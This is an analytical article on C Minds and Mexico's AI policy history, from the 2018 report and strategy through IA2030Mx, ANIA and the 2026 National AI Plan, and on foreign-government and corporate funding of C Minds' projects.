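# C Minds and civil-society-led AI strategy in Latin America: influence and criticisms

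## What C Minds is and what Mexico published in 2018

C Minds is a Mexican organisation that works on public policy for artificial intelligence (AI) and other new technologies, mainly in Latin America. It played a large part in Mexico's first attempt at a national AI strategy. In 2018 it wrote a policy report on AI in Mexico with Oxford Insights, a British consultancy. The Office of the President launched an AI strategy the same year. C Minds also helped found IA2030Mx, a coalition of public bodies, companies, universities and civil-society groups intended to keep the work going when governments changed.

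Enrique Zapata and Constanza Gomez-Mont, the founder of C Minds, helped run the Mexican initiative and later wrote the fullest account of it. They call Mexico's experience a "blueprint" for other governments. By the time they wrote that account, Zapata had moved to CAF, the Latin American development bank. CAF's catalogue describes their policy brief on the same events, *Mexico* (Gomez-Mont and Zapata, 2020), as an account by the initiative's leaders "from government and civil society". Most of what outsiders know about the content of the 2018 strategy comes from these two people.

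### The organisation

Claudia Del Pozo, a director at C Minds, said it started in 2012 in an interview with Gozain (2022), published as *Working Toward the Ethical, Responsible Use of AI*. Around the time of the 2018 report, it also went by "C Minds by PIDES". Tecnológico de Monterrey's *Inteligencia artificial, lista para automatizar nuestro mundo*, a note on a policy meeting about big data and AI, lists it under that name among the participants, with Oxford Insights, the British Embassy and the federal digital strategy office. PIDES was a Mexican social-innovation group, and the wording suggests that C Minds began as one of its brands or projects.

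Descriptions of the organisation vary. Harvard's centre for Latin American studies, DRCLAS, once advertised internships there, and its listing, *C Minds*, describes a "tech4impact agency" with headquarters in San Francisco and a second office in Mexico City. Del Pozo called it a "women-led think tank" and then "an innovation agency". Gomez-Mont's World Economic Forum biography uses both "action tank" and "think-and-do-tank". None of these profiles gives its legal form, so it is unclear from them whether C Minds is a registered non-profit, a company, or a pair of entities in two countries.

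That gap matters for the phrase "civil society", which usually means non-profit organisations outside the state that pursue a public purpose. C Minds is outside the state and has a stated public purpose, but it works more like a consultancy. Del Pozo told Gozain that C Minds may first work for a company as a contractor, through a tender, and later design new projects with it. In the Harvard listing, "NGOs, civil society" are among the groups the agency works with, alongside governments and industry, much as a consultancy would list its clients.

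There are also reasons to count C Minds as civil society. Gomez-Mont has founded non-governmental organisations and sat on the group that drafted UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, and CAF counts her as the civil-society half of the 2018 leadership. C Minds can fairly be described as a consultancy with a social mission that fills the civil-society role in policy discussions. The distinction affects how much credit it should get, because a group commissioned to write about a strategy may be helping a government do what it already wanted to do, while a group that campaigns successfully for one has changed the government's position.

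### What counts as a national AI strategy

Canada announced the first national AI strategy in March 2017. *Building an AI World* (Dutton, 2018), a survey for the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, counted 18 by November 2018. It defined a strategy as a set of coordinated government policies that aim to maximise AI's benefits, and minimise its costs, for the economy and society. Because the policies had to be coordinated, the count excludes countries that fund AI research without an overall plan. It also excludes broad digital strategies in which AI is only one topic.

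Nine of the 18 strategies came with specific policies and funding. Dutton called the other nine "guiding" documents because they set objectives for later policymaking and had no funding at launch. Mexico's strategy belongs with the second group because *Building an AI World* (Kung, 2020), the second edition of the same survey, lists no funding for it.

Some countries had two documents on AI, one by outside experts and one by the government. In Britain, Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti reviewed the AI industry in October 2017, and the government took up many of their 18 recommendations in its own strategy six months later. France's strategy drew on a report by the mathematician Cédric Villani. Mexico also had two such documents, but many later descriptions treat them as one.

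### The 2018 report

The report's full title is *Towards an AI Strategy in Mexico: Harnessing the AI Revolution*. According to *An Overview of National AI Strategies* (Dutton, 2018), a running list of countries' plans, the British Embassy in Mexico commissioned the report, the UK's Prosperity Fund paid for it, and Oxford Insights and C Minds wrote it in close collaboration with the Mexican government. Zapata and Gomez-Mont say the British and Mexican governments commissioned it jointly.

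Accounts also differ on how many people the team consulted. Zapata and Gomez-Mont write that the report summarised the views of more than 80 national experts. Dutton's list gives the number of interviews as over 60. Cristina Martínez Pinto, who directed C Minds' AI for Good Lab, discussed the project with Malta Business Weekly, which reported that the team interviewed 68 experts. These figures could all be correct if some experts contributed without a formal interview, but 68 is the safer figure for the number of interviews. The interviewees came from government, industry, start-ups, universities and civil society.

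The authors sorted their recommendations into five areas. DataGovHub's *Mexico AI Strategy*, a summary by a research group at George Washington University, sets many of them out:

- For governance and public services, they proposed an AI steering group and an Office for AI to support implementation across government departments.
- For research and development, they wanted a national centre for AI research and a "data sandbox" in which researchers and companies could share data.
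- On skills, they recommended AI training and certificates for civil servants, computational learning in schools, and more master's and doctoral places in AI and data science.
- On data infrastructure, they asked the government to maintain its open data, create datasets that represent Mexico, and update privacy law.
- On ethics and regulation, they proposed a Mexican AI ethics council that would issue guidelines and quality marks, and a review of competition law to take account of the value of data.

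Kung's profile of the report also lists a government fund for AI and the use of public procurement to encourage new AI technologies. The profile has no entry under "inclusion", one of the survey's eight policy areas, which is surprising because C Minds says it aims for an inclusive technological revolution. The report also estimated AI's effects on the Mexican labour market over the following 20 years. It was a "living document" that anyone could edit online.

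Most of these proposals are to create a specific body or change a specific law, so readers can check later whether that happened.

### The 2018 strategy

The strategy is a much thinner thing, at least in the form that has survived. Zapata and Gomez-Mont write that the Office of the President launched it in March 2018, in collaboration with civil society and academia, with five actions:

1. Build an inclusive governance framework through an AI subcommission, led by the Office of the President, with seats for industry, civil society, universities and some local governments.
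2. Identify how industry uses AI and what it needs, through an exercise by the telecommunications industry's chamber, and collect good practices within government.
3. Put the report's medium- and long-term recommendations out to public consultation.
4. Support Mexico's leadership on AI in international forums such as the OECD and the G20.
5. Promote continuity between administrations by working with all interested parties towards an official national AI policy.

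The list of actions contains fewer commitments than the report proposed. The subcommission resembles the steering group that Oxford Insights and C Minds had proposed, but the list omits the research centre, the government fund and the ethics council. The third action is to consult on the longer-term recommendations, with no promise to adopt any of them. Under the fifth, an official national policy is still to come. Zapata and Gomez-Mont list no budget, deadline or numerical target for any of the actions.

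The government also issued a more specific document that year, the *Principles and Impact Analysis Guide for the Development and Use of Systems*, which covers AI in the federal administration. Its OECD catalogue entry lists the digital strategy office, the AI subcommission and the civil service ministry as the responsible bodies. The subcommission therefore existed, at least formally, before the change of government in December 2018.

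The strategy came out in March 2018, although the report it drew on was not published until June. The government could hardly have planned the third action, a consultation on the report's recommendations, without having seen them. Zapata and Gomez-Mont write that the assessment and recommendations were "in place" when the strategy came out. Dutton, writing in July 2018, also describes an announcement about the report in March and its release in June. Most likely, officials had the findings by March, perhaps in draft, and the authors published the finished text three months later.

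Dutton's wording also shows how people began to confuse the report with the strategy. In his view, the March announcement turned the report into official government policy. Anyone who accepts that will conclude that whoever wrote the report also wrote the strategy.

### Who gets the credit

Many have treated the report as Mexico's national strategy, including Kung and DataGovHub. Stanford University's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* also lists Mexico under 2018 but names a different document, a short version of an agenda that IA2030Mx produced in 2019. An advisory council to Mexico's telecommunications regulator, the IFT, dates a "National AI Strategy" to 2019 and says civil-society organisations drew it up with universities, industry and government representatives.

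C Minds' own people have not been consistent either. Del Pozo told Gozain that in 2019 C Minds "authored Mexico's National AI Strategy" with the British Embassy and Oxford Insights. Those partners worked on the 2018 report, so Del Pozo got both the document and the year wrong. Gomez-Mont's biography makes a narrower claim, that C Minds led work on a 2018 white paper, which "catalyzed" the government's strategy. Martínez Pinto was more cautious still, telling Malta Business Weekly after the report came out about "a future Mexican AI strategy", as if the country did not yet have one.

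C Minds co-wrote the report, and the Office of the President issued the strategy. The overlap between the steering group and the subcommission and the consultation planned for the report's other recommendations support Gomez-Mont's claim of influence, but not a claim of authorship.

### First in Latin America, and among the first ten

One of the two claims usually made about the 2018 strategy, that it made Mexico the first country in Latin America to have one, is well supported. In August 2019, Convergencialatina's trade-press article *National AI strategies* (2019) called Mexico the only country in the region to have formally presented a strategy, and DataGovHub's *G20 AI Strategies* (2019) listed "No dedicated plan" for Argentina and Brazil. In January 2020, Kung still listed Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Uruguay as drafting theirs. Colombia came closest, with a policy that AI Index dates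 to 2019. Brazil had a general digital strategy in 2018, but CIFAR and AI Index both exclude it because AI was not its main subject. *Análisis de las estrategias nacionales de inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (García Benítez and Ruvalcaba-Gómez, 2021) makes a more modest claim, that Mexico is considered the first in the region to begin work on a strategy.

The other claim, that Mexico was among the first ten countries in the world, depends on which documents count and their dates. Dutton's list gives dates for most countries' plans. Kung later applied stricter criteria and excluded the early documents from Denmark, Finland and Italy. The table gives Mexico's position on both lists, leaving out the European Union and the joint Nordic-Baltic declaration. Dutton gives no month for India or South Korea, so the count assumes that both countries' plans came after March and allows for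 either order of the June plans.

| List | Counting from the March 2018 launch | Counting from the June 2018 report |
|---|---|---|
| Dutton, all countries with a plan | 9th to 11th | 13th to 15th |
| Kung, stricter criteria | 7th or 8th | 10th to 12th |

The claim clearly holds only with the March date and the stricter list. With the June date, which is that of the document Kung and DataGovHub treat as the strategy, it fails or barely holds. Del Pozo's version, in which C Minds wrote the strategy in 2019 and Mexico was still among the first ten, cannot be right by any of these counts.

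Mexico's early start was also easy to miss. Dutton left the country out of the original list on June 28, 2018, and added it two weeks later. In 2019 the OECD named eight countries with targeted AI strategies but did not include Mexico, which is a member.

### The missing text

In 2022 the OECD and CAF published a review of how governments in Latin America and the Caribbean use AI. Its chapter on national plans, *LAC Artificial Intelligence strategies*, accepts that Mexico was first in the region but states that its strategy "is not publicly available and thus could not be reviewed". The reviewers could not tell whether the strategy was still active policy, and the Mexican government did not answer when they asked.

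Mexico seems to have published an announcement of the strategy in 2018. Undated slides by ivanvladimir cite the strategy as a presidential communiqué on the government's website. In September 2018 Yolanda Martínez, the head of the federal digital strategy office, spoke at a conference in Peru. Her presentation, CADE Digital's *Estado digital, el momento de las grandes decisiones* (2018), has one slide on emerging technologies that names the national AI strategy. The slide has three links, and the one that fits the strategy leads to the website of IA2030Mx. A longer government text may have existed and later disappeared, or there may never have been much more than the five actions.

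The OECD's account of the strategy's content is not independent evidence, because the reviewers still had no text to examine and relied on later reporting by people involved in creating the strategy. Their five lessons from Mexico closely follow the five recommendations in Zapata and Gomez-Mont's article, and Zapata had worked at CAF, which co-published the review.

Mexico's claim to early leadership therefore rests more on the date of its strategy than on the contents. The reviewers compared other countries' strategies by checking for measurable goals, responsible bodies, time frames, funding and monitoring. Without a text, they could not assess Mexico on any of these, and nobody outside the original group can say whether the 2018 strategy was better or worse than later ones. Being first would count for more if later governments in Mexico or elsewhere had been able to read the document and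 build on it. In 2026, Niño-Mendoza and Moreno-Brid, of Mexico's national university, still counted the lack of a comprehensive national AI strategy among the country's critical weaknesses.

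## What happened to the strategy under three governments

Mexican presidents serve a single six-year term. Enrique Peña Nieto's government launched the 2018 strategy about nine months before it left office. Andrés Manuel López Obrador took over in December 2018, and Claudia Sheinbaum succeeded him in October 2024. The next government would have to take up anything Peña Nieto's left unfinished, so the other four actions depended heavily on the fifth, continuity between administrations.

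### The continuity model

The people behind the strategy tried to solve this problem by moving the work outside government. Their model has four steps:

1. A coalition of organisations holds the network together, so that contacts and knowledge do not disappear when officials lose their posts.
2. The coalition consults the public about what the country needs from AI.
3. Working groups turn the answers into an agenda.
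4. The coalition offers the agenda to the next administration as a basis for official policy.

A coalition can carry out the first three steps with volunteers and a small budget, but the fourth depends on the government, because a coalition cannot pass laws, appoint officials or spend public money. A new government loses little by ignoring an agenda it did not ask for.

### IA2030Mx and the 2020 Agenda

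Accounts differ on who led the founding of IA2030Mx in 2018. Zapata and Gomez-Mont write that the government launched the coalition in partnership with institutions from industry, civil society and academia. The entry for the coalition's *Mexican National AI Agenda* in the OECD's online catalogue of AI policies instead credits nine institutions "from all sectors" and calls the result a "citizen coalition". The difference matters for the civil-society-led model because a new government could more easily dismiss a coalition that its predecessor had launched than one that citizens had set up.

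The coalition grew from 10 institutions to more than 110, by Zapata and Gomez-Mont's count. They do not explain what members had to do, so the figure may be a better measure of how many organisations lent their names than of how many did any work.

One of the coalition's first acts was a national public consultation on AI. According to the OECD review, the findings led the coalition to develop a more comprehensive strategy. That work began in late 2019 in six groups, which C Minds chaired:

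- AI ethics
- governance, government and public services
- research and development
- skills, capacities and education
- data, digital infrastructure and cybersecurity
- Mexicans abroad

The first five groups closely followed the five areas of the 2018 report, and only the group on Mexicans abroad was entirely new. C Minds had co-written the original recommendations and then chaired the groups that developed them. This helped continuity but may also have made it harder for the consultation to change the direction of the work.

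The coalition published the Agenda in September 2020. The Agenda's stated aims were to make companies more competitive, support inclusive development, reduce inequality and lay the foundations for ethical AI. The catalogue entry, however, repeats the five actions of the 2018 strategy almost word for word under "objectives". They include opening the 2018 report's recommendations to public consultation, although the coalition had held its consultation before writing the Agenda. The entry is therefore a reasonable guide to the Agenda's themes but a poor one to its specific proposals.

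The entry lists estimated spending of €120,000 a year, which might pay for a small secretariat but not for the research centre or government AI fund that the 2018 report had recommended. The coalition's own board writes the progress reports. The entry also records an evaluation, but the results are not public.

The timing was also poor. A short version of the agenda existed in 2019, but by the time the coalition published the full text, López Obrador had been in office for 21 months and his government had already set its priorities.

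### The halt after December 2018

Zapata and Gomez-Mont write that much of the government's digital work "took a halt" after the change of administration because policy priorities had shifted. The OECD review gives the same account, citing officials who had worked on the 2018 assessment and strategy. Both accounts therefore come from people whose project had lost its backing.

Dora-Luz Flores, a computer engineer at the Autonomous University of Baja California, wrote *Creating a national lead agency for artificial intelligence* for the International Science Council. Flores names Mexico's austerity policy as an obstacle to AI initiatives and argues that it keeps the country a user of foreign technology.

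Flores describes a bill of October 2023 that would have created a Mexican Agency for the Development of Artificial Intelligence, with a 14-member board headed by the president. The agency's main tasks would have included writing a national AI strategy, so the bill's sponsors evidently did not think the 2018 strategy or the 2020 Agenda already filled that role. Flores's main text describes the agency as a proposal with further legislative stages to go, although the key points at the top of her chapter refer to it as already created.

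In 2022 the OECD and CAF could not establish the status of the 2018 strategy or whether the government had adopted the 2020 Agenda. There is some evidence that it had. Mexico included the Agenda in its submissions to the OECD catalogue, and the entry lists the Ministry of Economy alongside IA2030Mx as responsible for developing it. But the entry does not describe anything the ministry did, and it assigns implementation to ANIA "and other actors". The OECD and CAF also got no clarification from the government, which could easily have given it if it had been carrying out the Agenda.

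The table compares the five actions of 2018 with the evidence for what happened to them.

| Action | Outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Create an AI subcommission | Partly done | The subcommission shared responsibility for the government's 2018 guide to AI principles and impact analysis. There is no sign of it after the change of government. |
| Identify industry's uses and needs, and good practice in government | Unknown | Zapata and Gomez-Mont name the telecommunications chamber as the body in charge of the industry exercise but report no findings. |
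| Consult the public on the report's recommendations | Done, by the coalition | The OECD review describes a national consultation on AI by IA2030Mx. It does not specify whether the questions covered each recommendation. |
| Support Mexico's leadership in international forums | Partly done | Zapata and Gomez-Mont report that Mexico formed a UN working group with 34 countries and led a regional group on emerging technologies. Whether either role outlasted 2018 is unknown. |
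| Promote continuity towards an official national policy | Dropped by the government, continued by the coalition | IA2030Mx wrote the 2020 Agenda, but the OECD and CAF could not confirm that the government had adopted it. |

The first government could finish some of this work before it left office, and the coalition could hold a consultation without official help. But a working subcommission and an official policy both needed the second government's support, which neither appears to have had.

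### ANIA and the second attempt

The next attempt began in 2023 with ANIA, the alliance that formed around the Mexican Senate. It proposed an agenda for 2024-2030, the years of the next presidential term, evidently intended for whoever won the 2024 election. ANIA's timing was better than that of IA2030Mx, which had finished its agenda well after a new president took office.

The proposal contains eight policy recommendations and 56 actions to implement them, according to *ANIA Mexico Use Case* (González Zepeda and Martínez Pinto, 2024), a study published by CAF. ANIA also made recommendations on regulation, governance and indicators. Its training programme, AcademIA, reached more than 3,000 participants, and the alliance documented 14 AI projects in key sectors.

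An alliance can produce all of these without a government's agreement, so they do not show that anyone in power took up the 56 actions. The OECD catalogue's entry for the *Propuesta de Agenda Nacional de la Inteligencia Artificial para México 2024-2030* lists no evaluation. A related entry describes an analysis that ANIA worked on with the British Embassy, which had commissioned the 2018 report. The analysis was meant to update what was known about AI in Mexico and promote technical exchange between the two countries. ANIA also saw a need for an AI "sandbox", a controlled setting for testing new technology and the rules that might apply to it.

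Some of the same people were involved throughout. Cristina Martínez Pinto, who had led C Minds' AI for Good Lab, co-founded IA2030Mx and later co-wrote the CAF study of ANIA. Zapata worked for CAF after the 2018 initiative. CAF partnered on the study with Microsoft, which has a commercial interest in how governments regulate and buy AI. The study presents ANIA as a "replicable" model for the region, much as Zapata and Gomez-Mont had called the earlier work a blueprint. This overlap is good evidence that the network survived, but it also means people from the network wrote much of the case for its success.

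It is hard to tell how far ANIA continued the 2020 Agenda. The OECD catalogue lists ANIA as one of the bodies implementing that document, yet ANIA later proposed its own agenda. Its base in the Senate gave it limited protection from elections, because Mexico elects its whole Senate at the same time as its president. The 2024 election changed both.

### The 2026 Plan

Sheinbaum's government instead created the Agency for Digital Transformation and Telecommunications (ATDT) in November 2024, which wrote the National Artificial Intelligence Plan. Aristegui Noticias' *México busca consolidar 'soberanía tecnológica' con Plan Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2026) dates the Plan's presentation to April 2026 but notes that it became widely known only in early September. Slides for gLOCAL Evaluation Week (2026), a series of events about evaluation, already described the Plan in June. According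 to Salazar's newspaper column *Plan Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial (PNIA)* (2026), the document had been available for months and drew attention in September because the president decided it should.

The Plan's main theme is technological sovereignty, which it defines as the collective capacity to direct scientific innovation towards the interests of the population. The government wants to avoid depending on foreign technology companies. Aristegui Noticias lists several projects:

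- Federal agencies have allocated about 6 billion pesos to a supercomputer called Coatlicue, and planned to lay the first stone in June 2026.
- The government has spent 7 million dollars on modernising a data centre in Aguascalientes and is preparing a second site in Tulancingo.
- A public training centre for AI has enrolled a first class of 10,000 students. It offers free courses through an alliance with 14 global technology companies, which sits a little awkwardly with the aim of independence from them.
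- An "AI Factory" designs software for public use and worked on six priority projects in its first year.
- A digital assistant called Ventanilla 24/7 helps people find federal procedures by interpreting questions in everyday language.

These are more concrete than anything in the 2018 strategy, although some of the figures are uncertain. Aristegui Noticias reports that the AI Factory coordinates 100 experts, but *Fábrica de Inteligencia Artificial de la ATDT desarrolla soluciones para mejorar servicios* (Aguilar Alcántara, 2026) put the number at 20 specialists in October. The larger figure may include people from other agencies, or the team may be smaller than the Plan suggested.

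The Plan has no legal force. Salazar points out that it is neither a law nor a presidential decree, and that it contains no mechanisms for implementation. He still considers it well structured and realistic, and thinks it could become the basis for future regulation. The listed projects could be working without such mechanisms because several of them did not depend on the Plan. For example, the government had presented its ethical principles for AI in January, three months before the Plan.

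Its budget is similarly spread out. The sums for Coatlicue and Aguascalientes are for individual projects, and Aristegui Noticias gives no total for the Plan. The ATDT's wider work has to compete for money every year, because all actions in the agency's 2025-2030 programme draw on what the annual federal budget approves for the bodies involved.

It is also unclear from press coverage whether the Plan builds on the earlier documents. Aristegui Noticias does not mention the 2018 strategy, the 2020 Agenda or ANIA's proposal, but a news summary could easily omit a citation, so the Plan could still have drawn on them. The only earlier document the outlet connects to the Plan is the Chapultepec Principles, the government's January declaration on AI ethics. Secihti, the federal science ministry, and the ATDT presented the declaration at a forum on AI in public life (Secihti, 2026). Its principles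 include transparent algorithms and a responsible human behind every automated public decision. The government's 2018 principles, based on Canadian models, had already addressed some of the same issues.

It is also unclear whether Mexico can carry out the Plan. El Economista's *México tiene una política de IA, pero está rezagada* (2026) reports that a study by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian research centre, identifies execution as one of the main limits for countries like Mexico, even where strategies and programmes exist. The study's data on government capacity predate the Plan, so they cannot show whether it has helped. In November 2026, though, specialists in Periódico Zócalo's *México se rezaga en inteligencia artificial por falta de coordinación* (2026) still described the government's AI efforts as scattered.

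### The general AI law

As of early December 2026, Mexico had no general law on AI, though Karina Isabel Ruiz Ruiz, a senator from the governing party, Morena, had proposed a national one in February. In November the Mexican Academy of Communication reported that it had made 58 proposals on an AI bill in the Senate. Quadratín Querétaro's *Presenta AMDC ante Senado 58 propuestas para ley de IA* (2026) adds that two members of the lower house, Patricia Mercado and Mariana Benítez, were preparing another bill.

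The states have moved faster. El Economista's *Hay 200 iniciativas estatales vinculadas con la inteligencia artificial en México* (2026) counted 200 state-level proposals by August, of which 39 had passed. Only Chiapas had none. Without a general law, companies work under sector-specific rules.

Sheinbaum has asked for more discussion first. Uribe's *Sheinbaum llama al debate sobre impacto de la IA en el mundo* (2026) reports that she called for a debate on September 24 and opposed banning AI. On December 3 she said that Mexico could not fall behind on regulation but had to avoid mistakes in drafting it. Castillo Vázquez's *México no puede quedarse atrás en la regulación de la IA* (2026) reports that experts and legislators will take part, and that Sheinbaum had already asked a visiting OpenAI representative for the company's views. Forums on regulating AI will take place in 2027. El Imparcial's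 *Sheinbaum anuncia foros para regular la inteligencia artificial en México durante 2027* (2026) treated this as an announcement, while Periódico Zócalo's *Aplaza Sheinbaum a 2027 foros para regular la inteligencia artificial en México* (2026) called it a postponement, since she had raised the need for regulation earlier in the year.

### Did the network and its ideas survive?

Writing during the pandemic, Zapata and Gomez-Mont argued that the halt "shouldn't overshadow the progress". They pointed to Mexico's early start and described the coalition as "stronger than ever". The coalition was also taking part in legislative initiatives on AI through its members.

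The OECD review found the IA2030Mx coalition still at work in 2022, and Flores later described it as an ongoing initiative. She also credits it with advancing research, scholarships and international collaboration, but she gives no specific examples, and her only source on the coalition is its own website. Her chapter is therefore better evidence that IA2030Mx continued than that it achieved these things.

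The evidence that its ideas survived in government is weaker. The 2026 Plan covers ethics, training and infrastructure, as IA2030Mx did, but so do many national AI strategies. The OECD review found provisions on ethical and trustworthy AI in all the Latin American strategies it examined. Distinctive ideas, such as the coalition's work on Mexicans abroad, would be stronger evidence of influence, but none appears in Aristegui Noticias' summary of the Plan. Interest in AI also grew around the world after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, which gave Sheinbaum's government a reason to write a plan even if the coalition had never existed.

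The criticism that no government adopted the coalition's work is mostly fair. López Obrador's government listed the 2020 Agenda with the OECD, but there is no clear sign that it carried the agenda out, and Sheinbaum's government had its own agency write a new plan. IA2030Mx could not have forced either government to act, but its founders' own goal in 2018 was an official national policy, so it is reasonable to judge the model by that goal.

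Recent accounts of Mexico's first AI strategy are unreliable. Ruiz Ruiz's bill, *Ley Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2026), dates the country's first AI strategy document to 2019 and divides it into AI for society and AI for the economy. That matches neither the 2018 strategy nor the 2020 Agenda, although she may have meant the coalition's short 2019 version. Hora Cero's *La Estrategia Nacional de IA*, by the columnist José Reyez (October 2026), describes Mexico as publishing its "first" national AI strategy in 2026.

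## Foreign-government and corporate funding of C Minds' work

Mexican governments gave the early AI work little lasting support, and C Minds did many of its best-known projects with foreign governments, development banks and technology companies. These arrangements vary widely, from the 2018 report for the British Embassy to a test of AI transparency rules with Meta and a wildlife project with Huawei. Public descriptions of the Meta and Huawei projects list partners but do not identify who paid, and a partner may contribute money, staff, equipment or only its name.

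| | 2018 report | Open Loop Mexico | Tech4Nature Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid | British government | Unclear; Meta runs the wider programme | Unclear |
| Amount | Probably £74,980; C Minds' share unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Who chose the subject | British Embassy, probably with the Mexican government | Meta and its partners | Probably Huawei and IUCN, with local partners |
| Who produced the result | Oxford Insights and C Minds | Meta, C Minds and the Inter-American Development Bank | C Minds and its partners |

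### The British Embassy and the 2018 report

The British government's Prosperity Fund, announced in November 2015 to promote reform and growth in developing countries, paid for the 2018 report. More than 97% of the fund's money counted as official aid, so its main purpose had to be the development and welfare of the recipient countries. The government also wanted the fund to create opportunities for international business, including British companies, as a "secondary benefit". According to ICAI's *The cross-government Prosperity Fund*, a 2017 review by Britain's aid watchdog, no major British aid programme had made this an explicit objective before. Trade promotion became a higher priority for the fund after Britain voted to leave the European Union. But Britain does not tie its aid, so the government could not reserve the contracts for British firms.

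The programme in Mexico had the same mix of aims. In *Prosperity Fund Programme in Mexico*, a September 2017 notice, the British government wrote that it was sharing British practices and expertise and hoped for more trade and investment between the two countries. The programme had up to £2 million to spend in Mexico in 2017-18, of which £1.6 million was aid. A later notice, *Prosperity Fund Programme, Stimulating Economic growth in Mexico*, gives a total of around £60 million over eight years and lists four main areas: anti-corruption and the rule of law, cities, financial services and energy. AI was not one of them, so the 2018 report was probably a small side project.

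Contracts Finder (2018), the British government's database of public contracts, lists what looks like the contract for the report, a £74,980 award to Oxford Insights for work for the British Embassy in Mexico between December 4, 2017 and March 9, 2018. Any supplier could bid. The notice describes a digital skills strategy and a digital governance policy but mentions neither AI nor C Minds, so the link to the report is an inference. Still, the supplier, client and dates fit, and the end date would explain how Mexican officials had the findings in time for the strategy's launch that March. If this is the right contract, the report cost less than 4% of the fund's Mexican budget for the year.

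The embassy would then have set the broad subject in its tender, before it chose Oxford Insights. Zapata and Gomez-Mont credit the Mexican government with more of the initiative, writing that it decided in 2017 to start a national conversation about AI. Both accounts could be true, since the embassy had good reason to choose a subject that interested its hosts. At a policy meeting of the project's partners, embassy official Chris Wolf called Mexico a strategic partner. According to Tecnológico de Monterrey, he added that Britain planned to fund better business environments, digital economies and digital policies there.

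British officials took the commercial aim seriously. Canning House's *The Prosperity Fund opportunities in a time of change*, an account of an event on the fund, mentions British-made double-decker buses in Mexico City as one of its success stories. No similar sale is known to have been connected to the AI report, and none of the report's main recommendations favours British suppliers. The British embassy later circulated another document, which called for a Mexican AI agency and a national strategy, as reported in Energía Debate's *Propone Embajada Británica creación de una Agencia de Inteligencia Artificial en México*. In January 2026 it hosted a roundtable for British technology firms and Mexican businesses, according to Valverde's *United Kingdom, Mexico Set Path for AI and Data Sovereignty* (2026). This is evidence of continuing British interest in Mexican AI, but not of any influence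 on what C Minds wrote in 2018.

The fund itself had critics in Britain. Save the Children's *Cross-government Prosperity Fund* (2017) objected that it diverted money and expertise from health and education services for some of the world's poorest children. ICAI found that the fund had not been fully transparent and was concerned that some potential suppliers had been advising on programme design, often informally through embassies, which could create conflicts of interest. Both criticisms predate the AI report and concern the fund as a whole. There is no sign that Oxford Insights or C Minds gave such advice, or that the British government ever evaluated the report.

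### Meta and Open Loop Mexico

Meta runs Open Loop, a policy prototyping programme in which volunteer companies test a draft rule before any government adopts it. The Mexican project dealt with transparency and explainability, which roughly means telling people how an AI system works and why it reached a particular decision. Open Loop's *AI Transparency & Explainability* names Meta, C Minds' Eon Resilience Lab and the Inter-American Development Bank as the partners. INAI, then Mexico's public institute for transparency and data protection, supported the project.

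Open Loop's *How we work* describes the usual method:

1. The organisers identify what a regulator wants to achieve and which requirements look unclear, unworkable or expensive.
2. They bring together public bodies, academics, civil-society groups and companies.
3. This group writes the draft rule, a playbook on how to comply with it and a framework for judging the results.
4. Companies try out the rule and report on whether they understand it, whether it works, what it costs and whether it has unintended effects.
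5. The organisers publish the results with policy recommendations.

In Mexico, ten companies that use AI took part in the test between February and August 2021. Open Loop published its report in August 2023. It recommended that companies communicate clearly how their systems work and give short, understandable explanations of how they process data and make decisions. It also recommended building these explanations into the notifications, messages and images that users already see, and ensuring that the benefits of transparency outweigh its costs.

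The advice on viability matters most for regulation because a company could use it to argue against having to explain anything. Companies know what an explanation costs them but are much less able to judge its value to someone whose loan application their system has wrongly rejected.

A test with ten volunteers can reveal confusing wording or a requirement that is harder to meet than expected. It is a poor guide to how companies would behave under a binding rule, because companies with a lot to hide have little reason to volunteer and nobody penalises participants for bad explanations. Ten companies are also too few to represent Mexican business.

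It is also unclear who spoke for the public. Open Loop's ideal group includes consumer or civil-rights associations, but its account of the Mexican project names none. C Minds may have filled that role. But Claudia Del Pozo, who directed the lab, told Gozain that it was leading the project with Meta and the development bank, which would have made it hard for C Minds to act as an outside critic.

Meta and its partners also had more freedom in Mexico than in an earlier project with 12 companies in the Asia-Pacific region. Open Loop's *AI Transparency & Explainability Singapore* traces that project's draft rule to an existing AI governance framework in Singapore, so a government had already defined the problem. The Mexican project aimed to develop its own framework.

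Open Loop does not state a budget for the project. Meta probably paid some of the cost, since it runs the programme, but the development bank may have contributed too. Meta had an interest in the result whoever paid, because it uses AI to choose what people see on its services and might have to follow any general rule on explaining AI decisions.

No Mexican rule is known to have come out of the project. In August 2024, a year after Open Loop's report, Ricaurte, Cortés and colleagues wrote in *Hacia una política de inteligencia artificial centrada en los derechos humanos* that the country still had no specific instrument for governing AI. The state of Jalisco had issued rules on AI in its own administration the month before. These require transparent or explainable systems, according to the slides for gLOCAL Evaluation Week, but nothing connects them to Open Loop. INAI would have been an obvious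 body to turn the findings into official guidance, but Mexico has since abolished it in the same reforms that created the ATDT (Latinoamérica21, *The new digital agency and the risk of making citizens invisible*, 2025).

C Minds worked with Meta on other projects. An unofficial copy of C Minds' *Strengthening Online Privacy and Security Guidelines Could Benefit Over 30Million Children* lists an Open Loop project on privacy technology with two Uruguayan regulators. It also lists a report on Latin American views of the metaverse, the shared virtual worlds after which Meta renamed itself in 2021. In April 2022, Del Pozo told Gozain that the lab's latest work was about the metaverse. C Minds might have chosen that subject without Meta, but it was Meta's main business priority at the time.

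### Huawei, IUCN and Tech4Nature Mexico

Tech4Nature Mexico uses AI to monitor wildlife on the Yucatán Peninsula, especially jaguars. Automatic cameras and sound recorders collect data, and software trained on that data identifies the species. The Paris Peace Forum's *Tech4Nature Mexico* (2025), a project summary for that year's AI Action Summit, lists the Yucatán government, the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), the Chinese technology company Huawei and a local university among the collaborators.

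The summary does not list the funders. Huawei and IUCN also run Tech4Nature projects in other countries, so they probably set the general theme. Huawei may have supplied equipment, money or both.

The project's main products are tools for identifying jaguars and detecting other species, and training for local people in digital conservation technology. In its summary, the Paris Peace Forum also credits the project with effects on conservation policy and community well-being. The summary includes no figures for animals identified or the tools' accuracy, and no example of a policy that changed, so the wider effects are less well supported than the tools.

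Huawei's interest here differs from Meta's in Open Loop. Helping to protect jaguars can improve a company's reputation, but the project does not draft rules that Huawei would later have to follow. The summary describes Indigenous and youth communities as co-leaders. If that is accurate, local people had a larger role than in either of the other projects, although the summary does not specify which decisions they made.

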